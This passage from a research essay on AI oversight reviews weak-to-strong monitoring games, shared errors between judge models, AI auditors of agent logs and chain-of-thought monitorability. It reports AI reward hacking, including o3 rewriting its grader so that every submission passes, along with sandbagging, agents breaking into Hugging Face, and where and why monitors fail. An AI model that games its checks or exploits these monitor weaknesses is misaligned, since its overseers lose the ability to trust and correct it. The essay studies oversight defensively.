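|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Both roles improve, detection faster | 13.5% |
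| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognize a program with a deliberate hidden fault | Both roles improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also allow for intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each have an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. Even with the number of steps that gave the best result, success was below 15% in three of the four games.

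These numbers are more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because the opponents were following instructions in simple games and the estimates assume that the fitted trends continue without leveling off. In the code games the researchers ran, even the strongest opponents didn't win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable opponents produced working faults more often, but their working faults were no more likely to fool the overseer. The 10.0% therefore seems to depend heavily on extending the trends to stronger models.

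Similarly, *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that weak judges can supervise stronger models in some conditions, but not when the gap between them is too large. Neither work gives a general size of gap at which oversight fails, and the large differences between the four games suggest that there isn't one.

Even a small failure rate matters when a monitor is used repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate how long oversight would last if a single failure ended it permanently. If each use independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 50% after 69 uses.

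### When two models make the same mistake

An overseer also fails if it makes the same mistake as the agent. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this because two accurate models will agree often anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A measure called error consistency counts only the agreement beyond that:

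$$k = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a version of *k* that also accounts for which wrong answer each model favored and how strongly. Among 130 models, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even when comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers.

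The same study found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although the 7B model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, similarity still predicted higher scores after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and doesn't prove that similarity causes the bias. Its results are still a reason for caution about pairs such as Phi-4-mini and Phi-4, where the critic and agent come from the same family.

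The obvious remedy is an overseer from another family, but this may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both do so is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

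If each model wrongly accepts 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 16.6% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, while keeping the original correlation and lowering each error rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding more overseers also has limits, and they cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models contained only about as much independent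 information as two votes.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 40 is less than 50 and that it is more than 50, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look like correct agreement. The experiment tested fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model checks another's work. For a small overseer, the results suggest that coming from a different model family doesn't make up for frequent errors.

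### What carries over to trusted monitors

A monitor is called trusted because its operators believe it will not work against them. It may still be unable to check a stronger model's actions reliably.

The lessons from gates carry over best to monitors, because a gate doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Like gates, monitors face the base-rate problem, where most alarms are false because harm is rare. They also do damage when they stop good work. If false alarms are frequent, operators may raise the alarm threshold or stop reading the alerts, and the monitor then catches less harm than it did in testing.

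Average gains from advice are much weaker evidence for oversight. An advisor that raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 66% may be useless at detecting the one action in a thousand that matters. Results from agents that follow advice voluntarily also don't carry over to agents with different aims, which have no reason to act on a correction. One alternative is to advise someone other than the agent. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), the overseer reads a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned model and sends private advice only to the person.

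Operators also have to make sure the monitor is running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) would require developers to show separately that their monitors cover every internal use, that they can detect serious misbehavior, and that they are trustworthy. Coverage mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day earlier, but the system wasn't running during the test.

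### AI auditors reading agents' logs

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures on detection. The study used logs of leading models working on software and research tasks, collected by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Human reviewers had labeled some of these logs for misbehavior. Five models audited the logs: GPT-5, the small GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study also used a second set of logs, of risky behavior in work for real users.

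At an alarm threshold where auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. They caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to do badly and removing the instruction from its written reasoning. The detection rate could be quite different for sandbagging that arises on its own.

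OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking, and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With 98% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would arise if about 3.3% of logs contained misbehavior. If only one log in 1,000 did, there would be about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

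Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not a practical way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The reason is that known error rates can be subtracted from a total even when nobody knows which individual alarms are wrong. If auditors flag a share *f* of all logs, catch a share *s* of the bad ones and wrongly flag a share *q* of the good ones, the true share of bad logs is

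$$b = \frac{f-q}{s-q}$$

If 8% of logs are flagged, *s* is 98% and *q* is 5%, the estimated share of logs with misbehavior is 3.2%. If *q* is really 4%, the correct estimate is 4.3%. Even this use therefore requires an accurate measurement of the false-alarm rate, especially when misbehavior is rare.

METR's investigators relied on AI auditors to study the Hugging Face break-in. They spent roughly $400,000 on having models analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warned that their analysis agents were often unreliable, and that one, GPT-5.6 Sol, often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading. An auditor that reads an agent's reasoning has more evidence to work with, but it also sees the agent's justification for its actions.

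### What a monitor has to work with

How much a monitor can detect depends on the agent as well as the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as unauthorized actions and strategies. The primer says monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review before harm occurs, but warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

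Much of the evidence a monitor can use is in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at ICML 2026, found that monitors which read this text did better than monitors which saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper's full version also found, encouragingly, that weaker monitors got better at monitoring a strong agent when given more computation for reasoning, and that the extra computation helped more when they could also read the agent's reasoning.

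This advantage may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A small monitor that performs well today partly because agents explain themselves could get worse even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

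### Noticing trouble and understanding the work

A weak overseer may well be enough if it only has to notice trouble and call for help. In one of Hall and Thompson's logs, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that graded its program so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would accept them all as correct. Every auditor that read the logs recognized this as cheating, and recognizing it did not require the ability to solve the programming problem.

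Training can also make a small overseer much better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question models that had been given hidden behaviors and identify those behaviors. It scored 72.7 on the researchers' measure of audit quality, while the much larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Two early versions of the reward taught it to produce alarming findings or claim conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include models without hidden behaviors to keep false alarms low. The trained auditor also worked on harder targets in a different software setup. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to investigate, though the researchers had planted the behaviors it learned to find.

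Escalating only flagged logs to an expert saves money, but the expert can't correct the first overseer's misses because it never sees them. Suppose a small model reads every log and sends the 5% it flags to an expert, which cuts the expert's reading by 95%. If the small model catches 80% of the bad logs and the expert recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 72%. A perfect expert would raise this only to 80%. The first overseer can therefore be weak at other tasks, but it has to be good at spotting bad logs.

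An overseer may need to understand the agent's work to notice a problem with it. To recognize sandbagging, the overseer needs some idea of how well the agent could have done, since a deliberately poor result may look like an honest failure. A research agent might also test its own method against a badly tuned competing method. The code would run without any error or forbidden command, and the overseer would need to know the field to see that the comparison was unfair. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) accordingly counts understanding as part of oversight, along with the power to intervene.

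In a personal note on UK AISI's work, Taylor writes that deliberate misbehavior can usually be caught today, but worries about agents taking on tasks that people find harder to understand. Current practice partly reflects this concern. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitors are typically frontier models rather than small ones.

Which position is right seems to depend on the kind of misbehavior. A small overseer can recognize a changed grading function or an unauthorized payment however hard the task is, if it can see the relevant file or record. An unfair experiment or a subtly wrong design gets harder to recognize as the work becomes more advanced. A useful test would put the same kinds of misbehavior into increasingly difficult tasks and measure how quickly a small overseer's detection rate falls for each kind. Hall and Thompson's two categories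 are a start, but they differ in how the misbehavior was produced as well as in how much understanding it takes to detect.
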